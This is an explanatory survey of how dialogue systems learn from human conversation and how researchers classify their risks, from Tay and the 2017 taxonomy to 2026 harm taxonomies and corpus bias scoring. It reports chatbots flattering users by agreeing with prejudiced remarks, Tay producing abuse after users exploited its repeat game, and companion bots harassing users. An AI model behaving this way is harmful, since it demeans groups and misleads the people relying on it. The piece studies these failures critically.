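# Risk taxonomies for dialogue systems trained on human conversation

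## How dialogue systems learn from human conversation

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in natural language. Some give out train times or help with a lost password, and others, such as ChatGPT, will talk about nearly anything. The earliest followed rules written by a programmer. Most of those in use today are data-driven, meaning they learn to reply from a corpus, a large collection of text. Much of that text comes from people writing to one another with no chatbot in mind. People who talk freely sometimes insult each other, repeat prejudices or give away private details, and a program that learns from their conversations can pick up any of this. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) surveys these problems and measures some of them in four corpora that researchers commonly used.

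### Rules and examples

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from the 1960s, used hand-written rules to imitate a psychotherapist. According to Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), the program picked out the main keywords in a message, identified the context around them and applied a rule that rephrased the message, often as a question. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist, later built PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient and made crude, often abusive remarks. Hand-written rules can therefore produce abuse, but Colby included it deliberately, and anyone who read PARRY's rules could find it. A rule-based system can contain only the prejudices of the few people who write it. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that such systems may carry their makers' biases, but consider the problem worse for systems that learn, whose training conversations often come from online platforms and are hard to filter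 by hand.

Rules lasted longest in task-oriented systems, which help a user complete a specific task, such as booking a flight. Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, found that commercial systems of this type were still narrow and largely hand-built. Their designers can measure success by counting how often the booking goes through. Open-ended chat systems have no such task, so their designers have usually used human conversation as the standard. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, point out that researchers often score these systems on how human or engaging they seem, and that none of the usual methods directly takes safety into account. Current general-purpose chatbots fit both categories, since the same program can help a user fix a spreadsheet or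 talk about a divorce.

### Training on the next turn

Older dialogue systems used separate components to identify what the user wanted, track the state of the conversation, choose a response and put it into words. Engineers typically needed hand-labeled examples to train these components. An end-to-end system replaces them with one model that takes in the conversation so far and produces a reply. Training adjusts all the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) toward a single objective. This requires no hand labeling, because a recorded conversation already shows which reply came next.

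Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, illustrate training with a two-turn conversation in which one person says "ABC" and the other replies "WXYZ". The model, a neural network, reads the first turn one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of starting the reply. The actual reply starts with W, so training adjusts the parameters slightly to make W more probable after ABC. The model then receives W as well and is trained to predict X, and so on to the end of the reply. In use, the model has no true reply to follow, so it adds each token it predicts to the conversation and predicts the next.

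In symbols, the probability of a reply $w_1,\dots,w_n$ to a conversation $c$ is a product with one factor for each token:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the parameters to maximize the logarithm of this product, summed over all replies in the corpus.

This objective rewards a model for imitating the replies in its training data, regardless of whether they are kind or true. Suppose that a corpus contains a hundred replies to the same remark, seventy of them friendly and thirty insulting, and treat each kind as a single reply. The penalty on each example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the person wrote. A model that gives the insult a probability of 0.3 has an average penalty of about 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that gives the insult a probability of 0.01 has an average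 penalty of about 1.39, and further training will raise that probability toward 0.3. According to Serban and colleagues, a model that composes its replies one word at a time has to "simulate the behaviour of the agents in the training corpus".

Unlike in the example, the same remark seldom recurs in real training data, so the model has to generalize from similar ones, and it may do so badly. The designers' choices also affect the replies. The model above will never insult anyone if it always gives its most probable reply, but it will do so three times in ten if it draws replies at random according to their probabilities. Some end-to-end systems pick the best match from a fixed set of replies instead of composing their own, so the user may receive a sentence that one person once wrote to another. Dinan and colleagues warn against looking for the causes of bad replies only in the data, since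 modeling choices can amplify a bias it already contains.

Vinyals and Le said that their model was optimizing the wrong objective, because predicting the next sentence does not capture people's usual aims in talking, which are to exchange information and reach some longer-term end. Their results also show how strongly the training data affects a model's tone. They trained one model on chats from an IT help desk, and it asked users which operating system they had, walked them through commands and wished them a nice night. They trained a larger one on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. When a tester pressed that model for a definition of morality, it replied that it was not ashamed of being a philosopher, and when told to be moral, it answered "be a man!" It also said it was a lawyer when asked about its job one way and a doctor when asked another way. Vinyals and Le attributed such lapses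 to the simplicity of the model and the data. Subtitles mix the lines of thousands of characters, and imitating all of them does not particularly teach a model to keep a consistent identity.

### From film scripts to today's chatbots

Serban and colleagues estimate that open-ended dialogue systems need hundreds of millions or even billions of words of training text. That is more than a research group could easily commission, so researchers turned to existing conversations. Film dialogue covers many subjects and has less garbling and repetition than ordinary speech, but it refers to on-screen events that the model has no access to. Twitter has a similar problem because people react to news that their posts leave out. Technical support staff often follow a script, which makes their replies more uniform and easier to learn. The discussion site Reddit has an enormous volume of conversation, divided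 into communities with their own subjects and norms.

By 2021, dialogue systems were usually trained in two stages. Dinan and colleagues describe chat models that were first pretrained on very large collections of Twitter, Reddit or subtitle text. Some were then trained further on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of conversations that taught particular skills. Training after pretraining is now called post-training, and it does much more in current chatbots than it did then. Human trainers write demonstrations of good replies, which the model learns to imitate token by token, as in pretraining. People also rate or compare the model's own replies, and a further round of training makes the kinds of reply they preferred more probable. This last method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains the model to produce replies people approve of, whereas pretraining trains it to produce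 text that resembles a corpus. Because the judgments still come from people, they carry whatever prejudices the raters have.

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together reached billions of monthly users by late 2025. The core training method has stayed the same at this larger scale. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, as it appeared online in July 2026, still describes a model that learns to predict the next word. The text comes from the public internet (including forums and blogs), partner organizations, users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI also increasingly uses synthetic data, which is text that models generate for training. Before training, the company filters out material it does not want its models to learn from, such as hate speech and spam. It gives no figures for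 how much the filters catch or miss, so outsiders cannot judge from this account how much hateful text remains.

OpenAI's competitors use similar data. Meta lists public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's interactions with its AI features among its training sources. Microsoft trains on consumer data from Copilot, Bing and MSN unless the user opts out. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six leading US developers and found that all appeared to train their models on users' chats by default.

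### The case of Tay

The best-known failure of a chatbot that learned from the public is Microsoft's Tay. Microsoft released it on Twitter on March 23, 2016, with the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24, and by Neff and Nagy's count it posted more than 93,000 tweets in all. It soon began praising Hitler, posting conspiracy theories and abusing a game designer who was already a target of online harassment. Microsoft took it offline after sixteen hours, brought it back a week later and quickly withdrew it again. Writers on AI often cite Tay as proof that a system absorbs the prejudice in its training data. Whether it proves this depends on whether they mean the data Tay learned from before its release or what users fed it afterward.

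There is little evidence of how Tay was built beyond Microsoft's own account. OnMSFT's launch-day article, *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, quoted the company as saying that anonymized public data was Tay's "primary data source", that the developers had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" it, and that a staff including improvisational comedians had written further material. Fortune (2016) noted that Microsoft did not say what type of AI it had used. According to Neff and Nagy, Tay shared the technology of XiaoIce, Microsoft's popular Chinese chatbot, which stored conversational scenarios, searched them and ranked the possible answers. If that is right, Tay at least partly selected its replies from existing ones, and is only loosely comparable with Vinyals and Le's models, which generate replies word by word.

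The messages users sent Tay are much better documented. Tay had a game in which it repeated whatever a user told it to repeat. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows one user trying to draw Tay into an anti-Semitic remark, then invoking the game after Tay declined to comment on such issues. Members of the message boards 4chan and 8chan spread the trick. Tweets produced this way involve no learning, because Tay was only repeating the user's words.

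The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) traces many of Tay's worst tweets to copying, but also gives examples that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Tay also called feminism a cancer and, within the same fifteen hours, said it loved feminism. Such replies could have come from hostile messages Tay had taken in since the launch, from the public data it started with, or from a clumsy combination of harmless fragments. BuzzFeed News reported that Tay absorbed the abuse as part of its learning process, while Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said it was unclear how much Tay had learned from it.

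Henderson and colleagues claim more than this evidence supports. They write that the slurs and racial biases had been present in the content on which Tay trained, just after citing Neff and Nagy, who say that explaining how and why Tay became antisocial is not their goal. The claim is defensible if the training content includes what users sent after the launch, but no public evidence supports it for the original data. Neff and Nagy do observe that XiaoIce, which ran on functionally similar code, behaved far better on Chinese social networks, which suggests that Tay's users were the source of the problem. But XiaoIce presumably also started from different text in a different language, so the comparison cannot establish whether the users or the original data were responsible.

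Tay better illustrates a separate danger, which arises when a system keeps learning in public. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, use the term "learning software" for programs that change in response to their interactions, and argue that developers of such software should expect it to behave in ways they did not foresee. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, had said that a coordinated attack exploited a vulnerability in Tay. Miller and colleagues reply that learning software always has such a vulnerability, and that staff could have kept the abuse from the public by checking Tay's tweets before they went out. Developers have more time when a system learns from a fixed corpus, because they can examine the text before training begins.

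### Risks, harms and audits

A harm is damage to a person or group. Dinan and colleagues distinguish short-term harm, such as a user feeling insulted, from long-term harm, such as the reinforcement of a stereotype across society. A risk is the possibility of a harm, and it grows with the harm's likelihood and severity. A risk taxonomy is a set of named and defined categories into which researchers sort possible harms or their causes. A taxonomy of harms would put a racist tweet from Tay in the same category whether it came from the repeating game, hostile users' messages or the original data, but each cause has a different remedy. Developers could remove the game in the first case, stop or supervise the learning in the second, and clean the corpus in the third.

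Developers need some idea of what is in a corpus to clean it, but a corpus of a billion words is too large to read. A corpus audit uses automatic tools to score the whole corpus and estimate how much of it has a given property, such as hateful language. The results describe only the text, so showing harm requires further evidence. For example, a slur in a film script does not insult a user unless a system repeats it. Developers who train on human conversation therefore need to decide how to classify the risks and how to measure them in the data.

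## How researchers classify the risks

In 2017, Henderson and colleagues divided the risks of data-driven dialogue systems into six areas: bias, adversarial examples, privacy, safety, reinforcement learning and reproducibility. Researchers have since proposed dozens of other lists, for dialogue systems and for AI in general. Some sort risks by the kind of harm and others by what the system did in the conversation. One list from October 2026 is drawn from complaints on Reddit. Developers who work from a list mostly test for the risks on it, so the choice of list affects which problems they notice.

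### The six areas of 2017

Henderson and colleagues defined bias as prejudice for or against a person, group, idea or thing, particularly when expressed unfairly. This covers both an insult to women and a slanted account of a tax policy. They recommended that researchers collect more examples of biased language in dialogue to build better detectors. They also wanted an algorithmic definition of bias that matches the legal and social one, and cited the ban on discrimination in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

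An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model go wrong. In image recognition, it is typically a picture, altered too slightly for a person to see, that the model misidentifies. Text cannot be altered invisibly in this way, and open-ended conversation has no correct answer to compare a reply with. Researchers therefore still had to define the term for dialogue, which Henderson's group recommended they do. The group also suggested adding adversarial examples to the training data to make systems more robust.

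A system may violate privacy by repeating to a stranger what someone once said in confidence. The group showed that a small model could reveal invented secrets planted in its training data, and recommended automatic anonymization and differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the model.

Under safety, Henderson and colleagues dealt with accidents, meaning unintended or harmful behavior that results from poor design. A safe behavior has no offensive or harmful effect on the people talking to the system. Their main concerns were medical advice, users' mental health and systems unaware of their surroundings, such as a car's assistant that tells a driver to take a sharp left at high speed. They doubted that anyone could guarantee safety absolutely, since that would require a complete definition of safety in dialogue, so they recommended conditional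 guarantees. Developers would train a classifier to recognize unsafe replies, then limit the probability that the system produces a reply the classifier flags. Such a guarantee is only as good as the classifier. If the classifier misses sarcasm, the system could produce any amount of sarcastic abuse without exceeding the limit.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of the replies it tries out. Experimenting on real users can hurt them, and a badly chosen reward can reinforce the wrong behavior. The recommended precautions were to penalize unsafe behavior in the reward and restrict what the system may try. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has since made the choice of reward a concern for most chatbots, although developers usually do this training before release.

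Reproducibility means that other researchers can repeat a result. Henderson's group urged researchers to release their code, trained models and training details. There was no settled way to evaluate dialogue, so a researcher who released none of these could make a system look good by publishing only its best conversations.

### The adversarial test

Henderson and colleagues tested how much small changes in a user's message alter the reply, using two versions of a chatbot, one trained on Reddit discussions of films and the other on discussions of politics. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues explain in an online supplement that the chatbot retrieved ten stored replies whose original conversations resembled the current one, instead of composing new replies, and then ranked them by the probability that a second, generative model assigned to them.

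For each topic, the researchers wrote 20 base sentences, such as "Inside Out is really funny". A script made 1,000 misspelled variants of each by adding, deleting or changing one character at random, and the researchers wrote six paraphrases of each by hand. They then measured how similar each variant was to its base sentence, and how similar the replies to the two were. One of their three measures compares word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) and gives a score from 0 to 1. The other two are neural networks, an LSTM and a CNN, that rate similarity from 1 to 5. Each cell in the table shows the average similarity of the inputs, followed by that of the replies.

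| Topic and change | Word vectors (0 to 1) | LSTM (1 to 5) | CNN (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, one character | 0.93 / 0.67 | 2.88 / 2.06 | 4.52 / 2.75 |
| Films, paraphrase | 0.84 / 0.64 | 2.68 / 1.87 | 3.97 / 2.61 |
| Politics, one character | 0.94 / 0.75 | 2.99 / 2.38 | 4.56 / 3.30 |
| Politics, paraphrase | 0.85 / 0.77 | 2.35 / 2.52 | 3.86 / 3.39 |

Misspelled inputs about films scored 0.93 for similarity to the originals, while the replies scored 0.67. In one case, dropping a letter from "Inside" changed the reply from one that called the film hilarious to one that said it wasn't funny. Henderson and colleagues concluded that a misspelling or paraphrase can significantly change the meaning of the reply, even though the inputs are more alike than the replies. One exception was that, on the LSTM measure, the replies to paraphrased political sentences were more alike than the sentences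 themselves. The same measure scored sentences that differ by a single character only about 3 out of 5 for similarity, so it may be unreliable for misspelled text.

More importantly, the researchers give no baseline for unrelated replies. Even unrelated comments about films share some vocabulary, so they would probably score well above zero. Suppose each typo either left the reply unchanged, with a similarity of 1, or replaced it with an unrelated one. A mean of 0.67 would then imply that the reply changed just over 80% of the time if unrelated replies score 0.6 on average, but 55% of the time if they score 0.4. The published averages are compatible with either rate.

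The test also involved neither an attack nor a harm. The typos were random, whereas an adversarial example is by definition designed to mislead, and a person might reasonably hold either opinion of *Inside Out*. The researchers found that the chatbot was unstable, which would be far more serious in a system that gives medical advice.

### Judging a list

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a hazard, a potential source of damage, from the harm that may result. Bleach, for example, is a hazard, and a chemical burn is a harm. The 2017 list mixes the two and also includes reproducibility, which is a matter of research practice. A leaked secret is a harm, while adversarial examples and reinforcement learning are possible causes of harm. The list's safety and bias categories also overlap, since the 2017 group says a safe chatbot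 should not produce discriminatory content.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) judge taxonomies by the usual criteria: the categories should not overlap, should cover the whole field and should be no more numerous than necessary, and the taxonomy's creators should say how they will revise it. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues find that existing taxonomies often meet one criterion by failing another. Many cover a wide range of risks but let a risk fall into several categories, while others are compact but leave risks out. Another criterion is reliability, meaning that people who apply the categories independently classify risks the same way.

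How much the faults matter depends on what the list is for. Henderson and colleagues called their paper an initial survey, limited it mainly to matters that concern developers, and hoped to prompt research. For that purpose, an area needs only an open problem and people who could work on it, and both reinforcement learning and bias qualify. Mixing such categories becomes a problem when someone uses the list to count incidents. Suppose a chatbot rewarded for pleasing its users learns to flatter bigots. One reviewer might file the incident under bias and another under reinforcement learning. Both classifications would be correct, but the reviewers' totals would not be comparable.

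### The system's part in the conversation

Dinan and colleagues sort by what the system does in the exchange. They distinguish three effects:

- In the instigator effect, or Tay effect, the system itself produces harmful content.
- In the yea-sayer effect, or ELIZA effect, it agrees with a user's harmful remark or otherwise responds badly to it.
- In the impostor effect, it gives unsafe advice when someone's safety is at stake, as in a medical emergency.

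Any program that generates text can be an instigator. Dinan's group considers the yea-sayer and impostor effects specific to conversation, where the meaning of an utterance depends on what came before it. "I agree with you!" is harmless by itself but not in reply to a hateful statement.

The effects also call for different remedies. Dinan and colleagues think that developers may be able to use their choice of data and model to stop a system from instigating. To stop it from agreeing with a bigot or misadvising a patient, they have to enable it to recognize its situation so that it can, for example, consult a human expert. People will also agree more easily on some effects than on others. Bad medical advice often does measurable physical damage, but the line between politeness and improper agreement varies with culture. Even instigation can depend on the audience. In one of the group's examples,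 a chatbot read out a news story saying that Santa Claus was definitely dead, which is harmful only if a child is listening.

Tay is an awkward namesake for the instigator effect because many of its worst tweets came from the game of repeating what users said. Dinan's group associates that behavior with ELIZA.

The three effects do not cover leaks of personal information, worse performance for some groups of users, environmental costs or the relationships that people form with chatbots. Dinan and colleagues discuss these briefly but place them outside their scope. They defend the scheme as a guide to thinking where values differ and change, and do not prescribe what is safe. Like the routine checks that programmers run on software, the tests they published with it can reveal particular errors but cannot prove that none remain.

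### Six areas of harm

In the same year, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind drew up a much longer list. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) describes 21 risks in six areas and explains how the risks in each area arise.

| Area | How the risks arise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training data | A stereotype about a religion |
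| Information hazards | The model reveals or infers private or dangerous information | A stranger's home address |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives false or misleading statements a high probability | Bad legal advice |
| Malicious uses | People use the model to cause harm on purpose | A scam tailored to its victim |
| Human-computer interaction harms | People deal with the system by conversing with it | Misplaced trust in a chatbot that seems human |
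| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Worse jobs |

The DeepMind group marked each risk as observed or anticipated. It counted leaks of private training data as observed, but still only anticipated that a model might correctly infer private facts that weren't in that data.

Identifying how a risk arises is meant to help developers find a remedy, such as removing private data from the training text so that it cannot leak. But Weidinger and colleagues caution that a risk's origin is an imperfect guide to its remedy. Restricting who may use the model, for example, can reduce leaks without addressing their source. A remedy for one risk can also worsen another, as when measures against toxic language make a model work less well for some social groups.

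These areas do not follow a single principle either. Malicious use is defined by someone's intention and human-computer interaction by the way people use the system, while misinformation is a kind of content. If a swindler wins a victim's trust with a friendly chatbot and then lies about an investment, the case belongs in all three. The group called the taxonomy a snapshot and a starting point, to be updated as new problems appeared. The taxonomy left out the working conditions of people who label training data and any risk that depended on abilities several years away. Those years have passed, and chatbots now carry out tasks on users' computers, a use the list does not include.

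### One remark under three schemes

A single exchange shows how the schemes differ. Dinan and colleagues cite a test of Zo, another Microsoft chatbot. The tester wrote that women exaggerate their problems at work, and Zo answered with a short jeer at women. The first case to compare is a system that replies only "I agree".

Under the 2017 scheme this is bias, because the reply endorses a prejudice against a group. It is less clearly a safety failure, because Henderson and colleagues define safety by the effects on the people in the conversation. A user who already believes the remark is unlikely to be offended by agreement, and the women it wrongs are not present. If the developers rewarded the system for pleasing users, the reply also falls under reinforcement learning, as its cause. Three of the six areas therefore arguably apply to the exchange, but none of them is about agreeing with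 the user. A developer who tested for bias by scoring each reply on its own would not detect the problem with "I agree".

The same reply is a clear case of the yea-sayer effect in Dinan and colleagues' scheme. Zo's actual reply both agreed and added contempt, so it is also a case of the instigator effect. If the user is a manager deciding whether to dismiss a complaint, "I agree" is also bad advice with serious consequences, which may make it a case of the impostor effect. Dinan and colleagues apply that term mainly to medical advice, emergencies and self-harm, but they allow that other situations may qualify. The scheme does not separate replies by the kind of harm that follows, so agreeing with a user's plan to hurt themselves would fall under the same heading as agreeing with a user's remark about women.

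Weidinger and colleagues cover this harm under social stereotypes and unfair discrimination, where they separate representational harm, which demeans a group, from allocational harm, which unfairly denies its members resources or opportunities. The system's "I agree" causes representational harm immediately, and it leads to allocational harm if the manager dismisses the complaint. The exchange could also be classed as misinformation, since the system confirmed a false generalization.

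The mechanism that Weidinger and colleagues propose fits this example less well. They trace this area of risk to prejudice in the training data, but a system might agree that women exaggerate simply because it has learned to agree with whatever users say. Removing every sexist sentence from the corpus would not fix that. Testing the system on other remarks could help tell the two causes apart, because a system that agrees only about women has a different fault from one that also agrees that men exaggerate. Weidinger and colleagues note that some stereotyping is visible only across many outputs.

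The categories therefore overlap in all three schemes, but this matters little if people can give a risk more than one label. Derczynski and colleagues propose a card for each risk that lists every category that captures something essential about it, or notes that none does. They also consider taxonomies too broad for judging a particular product, because the same behavior can be a high risk in one use and a low risk in another. For example, false statements matter more in an answer about politics than in a short story. Each card therefore also records who could be harmed, how, and what has to happen first. In the "I agree" example, those conditions would include a user voicing the stereotype and, for the worst outcome, a user who has power over women's jobs.

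Overlapping categories may lead researchers to test the same risk twice, but gaps in a taxonomy are more dangerous because a risk that fits no category may not get tested at all.

### Combining the lists

Slattery and colleagues tried to close gaps in existing lists of risks by pooling the lists. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and found that writers often used one word for different things. Privacy, for instance, could mean that a model does not reveal its training data or that citizens are free from government surveillance.

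They sort the pooled risks in two ways. A causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release. A domain taxonomy records the subject, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. It started from the DeepMind group's work, and six of its domains closely follow that group's six areas. The seventh covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, including systems that pursue their own goals and systems whose interactions harm one another's users. Using two taxonomies avoids the confusion in the 2017 list, which mixed causes and harms in one set of categories.

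The causal questions can still be hard to answer for a system that learns from human conversation. In the example about women at work, the user supplies the prejudice and the system confirms it, so neither is the sole cause. The taxonomy puts such interactions in a category called "other", along with cases where the source was unclear. This category holds 21% of the coded risks. Timing can also be hard to classify. If the habit of agreeing came from the training data, the fault existed before release, but it harms nobody until a user receives the reply. Slattery and colleagues placed 62% of the pooled risks after release and 13% before.

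The researchers built the repository's domain taxonomy by trying to sort the collected risks into existing categories and changing the categories until the risks fitted. They could place 87% of the risks, and the rest lacked detail or did not meet their definition of a risk. Because they had shaped the categories around these same risks, the figure is weak evidence of how well new ones would fit. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. They also accept that a risk can belong to several domains, and that they gave up some precision for broader coverage. The repository contains no estimates of how likely or severe any risk is.

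On average, the source documents covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and only 7% mentioned the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. A developer who relies on a single published list is therefore likely to miss many risks. Combining lists reduces this problem but still leaves out any risk that none of the earlier writers thought of.

### Experts, complaints and transcripts

Lists published since 2024 differ most in where their categories come from. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) derives its categories mainly from existing literature and moral philosophy. Its list, HARM66+, has 66 harms in eleven categories, six for harms to individual people and five for harms to others, such as ecosystems, companies and political institutions. Khan and Prithula compared the categories with eleven ethical theories, including utilitarianism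 and the ethics of care, and argue that broad support among these theories keeps the list from depending on one moral outlook.

Khan and Prithula aimed for categories that do not overlap and together cover everything. To test whether each category was needed, they imagined removing it and asked whether the remaining ones could still express every harm without losing part of its moral meaning. They concluded that every category was needed. The test is reasonable, but two necessary categories can still overlap. For example, fraud is listed as a harm to companies and as a harm to individuals, and many frauds hurt both. Khan and Prithula's own example of students who lose control over their education to an automated system involves at least three of the 66 harms. Anyone counting incidents with HARM66+ would therefore still need rules for assigning multiple labels.

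Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, built their taxonomy from complaints on Reddit. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harms from AI. The model extracted short descriptions of the problems and merged duplicates in batches. It then arranged the 20,000 most common descriptions into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without guidance from an earlier taxonomy.

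The results include harms that expert lists tend to miss or include in broader categories. Gig workers complained about the algorithms that set their pay, and users mourned AI companions that a company had discontinued or changed. The researchers found that their taxonomy fully covered 13 of the 24 subdomains in the AI Risk Repository, partly covered eight and missed three. The three it missed were abstract harms, such as the concentration of power, which people seldom report on Reddit as having happened to them.

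The method has weaknesses at each step. In a check of 100 posts, 30% of those the model had accepted were not about harm from AI. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 would be errors. The researchers tolerated such errors to avoid losing unusual complaints. Two of them independently judged the labels on 60 posts and agreed about 72% of the time. General user frustration was by far the largest category, at 45% of posts. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and Rowe and colleagues do not present the posts as representative of the public.

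To be counted, a harm also has to bother someone enough to post about it. The user who said that women exaggerate would have had no reason to complain about a chatbot that agreed. None of the 47 subcategories is named for abusive or prejudiced replies, and the nearest is algorithmic discrimination. No subcategory is named for sycophancy either, although the extracted descriptions included "sycophancy and excessive agreement".

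Researchers have used actual conversations to classify the risks of companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) analyzed 35,390 posts and excerpts that Replika users had shared on Reddit, and found harmful behavior by the chatbot in 29.3% of them. Users chose which moments to share, so this figure doesn't measure how often Replika behaves harmfully overall. The researchers sorted the harmful behavior into six categories: relational transgression, harassment, verbal abuse, self-harm, false information and privacy violations.

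Zhang and colleagues also assign the chatbot one of four roles, according to how far it initiates the harm and takes part in it. As *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) summarizes them, a perpetrator causes harm directly, an instigator encourages the user to cause it, a facilitator provides the means, and an enabler supports harmful behavior that the user began. The system that agrees about women is an enabler here and a yea-sayer in the 2021 scheme of Dinan and colleagues. "Instigator" means something different in the two schemes. When Tay abuses someone unprompted, it is an instigator in the 2021 scheme but a perpetrator in this one, so counts of instigators from the two should not be added together. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* itself sorts risks by the traits of the companion that could cause harm.

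*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates cause from harm most carefully. Drawing on earlier research, it lists 14 behaviors that may indicate emotional overreliance on a chatbot, such as letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified, and 35 harms that may result from the relationship. A harm counts only if the conversation links it to the chatbot, so a user's mention of being lonely after a divorce would not be enough.

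Nguyen and colleagues then applied both lists to 114 conversations that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated, excluding those that consisted of role-play. At least one of the behaviors occurred in 63.2% of the conversations, but a visible harm occurred in only 10.5%. A single list of "relational risks" would have hidden this difference. The 63.2% should not be read as a rate of overreliance, because the most frequent behavior was telling the chatbot about one's private life, and the researchers stress that no single behavior establishes dependence or harm.

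This list also has the best evidence, among those from 2026, that people can apply it consistently. Three to five annotators labeled each conversation independently. Their median agreement for a category was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The figure covers only 36 of the 49 categories, because the other 13 harms never appeared in the conversations. Researchers would need a larger collection to find out whether those harms happen at all and whether annotators could recognize them.

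## Scoring a corpus for slanted wording, sentiment and readability

Annotators can label 114 conversations by hand, but a corpus audit relies on programs that give each sentence a numerical score. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues used three such programs to estimate how slanted a sentence's wording is, how positive or negative it sounds and how hard it is to read. All three are based on countable features, such as syllables or words from a fixed list, without working out what the sentence means.

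### The bias score

Hutto, Folds and Appling published the bias model in 2015 to measure slant in news stories. Its score runs from 0 (unbiased) to 3 (extremely biased). The model starts from 14 features of a sentence. Most are counts of certain kinds of words, such as hedges ("perhaps"), one-sided political terms and factive verbs, which present what follows as true ("realize"). Others measure the sentence as a whole, including how certain it sounds and how positive or negative it is. The model multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a fixed weight $b_i$ and adds up the results:

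$$\text{bias} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{14}x_{14}$$

The researchers used linear regression to find the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to a set of human ratings.

Hutto (2018), in *Computing for Social Science*, describes where those ratings came from. Ninety-one people read five invented news stories about either George W. Bush or Barack Obama. They rated each sentence from -3, extremely biased against the president, to 3, extremely biased in his favor. Hutto dropped the minus signs and averaged the ratings. In a story about outsourcing, a sentence estimating the number of jobs lost averaged 0.10. The story ended with the president rejecting limits on outsourcing. A version of the ending that attributed his decision to pressure from corporations averaged 1.35, and one that blamed his unwillingness to stand up to them averaged 1.90.

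The model explained 85.9% of the variance in the average ratings. However, the five stories had only 41 sentences in total, and Hutto had picked the 14 of 26 candidate features that best predicted the ratings of those sentences. With so few sentences, even 14 columns of random numbers would explain 35% of the variance on average. The usual correction for the number of features lowers 85.9% to about 78%, but doesn't account for the 12 Hutto discarded. Hutto also repeatedly fitted the model to nine-tenths of the sentences, predicted the ratings of the rest, and called the match "remarkably good". But Hutto seems to have chosen the features beforehand using all 41 sentences, which would make the match look better than it should.

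Hutto later listed several of these weaknesses and ran a larger test. Twelve judges rated 1,029 sentences from 100 real articles by the BBC, CNN, Fox News, MSNBC and the *New York Times*. Hutto revised the features and refitted the model, which this time explained 24.5% of the variance. The best of 26 statistical methods reached 31.7%. The invented stories had made the task easier, because the most biased sentence always came last and the researchers had written it to stand out.

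The 2017 audit used the earlier model, with its weights already set. In *Bias Statement Detector*, the guide to the released software, Hutto advertises the 85.9% figure and an accuracy above 97%, but doesn't explain what counts as accurate for a score on a continuous scale. The audit's bias scores therefore appear to rest on 41 invented news sentences, and nobody had checked the model against ratings of conversation.

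The 2018 version shows how a model of news can give misleading scores for chat. Each "I", "me" or "my" adds about 0.12 to the predicted bias, so the three in "I think I lost my keys" add 0.37. Such words often signal opinion in a news report, but in conversation people also use them to state ordinary facts about themselves. The earlier model's 14 features did not include first-person words, but they did include third-person pronouns and opinion words, which are also common in chat.

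### Slant is not discrimination

*It's All Relative* (Suresh, Wu and Grossglauser, 2023) defines bias in this sense as "inappropriate subjectivity". This differs from unfair treatment of a group. A landlord who writes "We do not rent to families from that country" discriminates without slanted wording. A rave review of a soup is slanted but wrongs nobody. A chatbot could also give one group of users worse advice in neutral sentences, and a researcher would notice only by comparing its replies to different users. The 2017 definition of bias covers both problems, but the bias score measures only slanted wording.

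People also disagree about which wording is slanted. *News Ninja* (Hinterreiter, Spinde and colleagues, 2024) compares two collections of news sentences that annotators had labeled as biased or not. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, crowd workers reached 0.21 and trained experts 0.39. Labeling is difficult partly because the same word can be neutral in one sentence and slanted in another. "Killed" is neutral in a report of an accident but slanted in a report that a politician "killed" an opponent in a speech.

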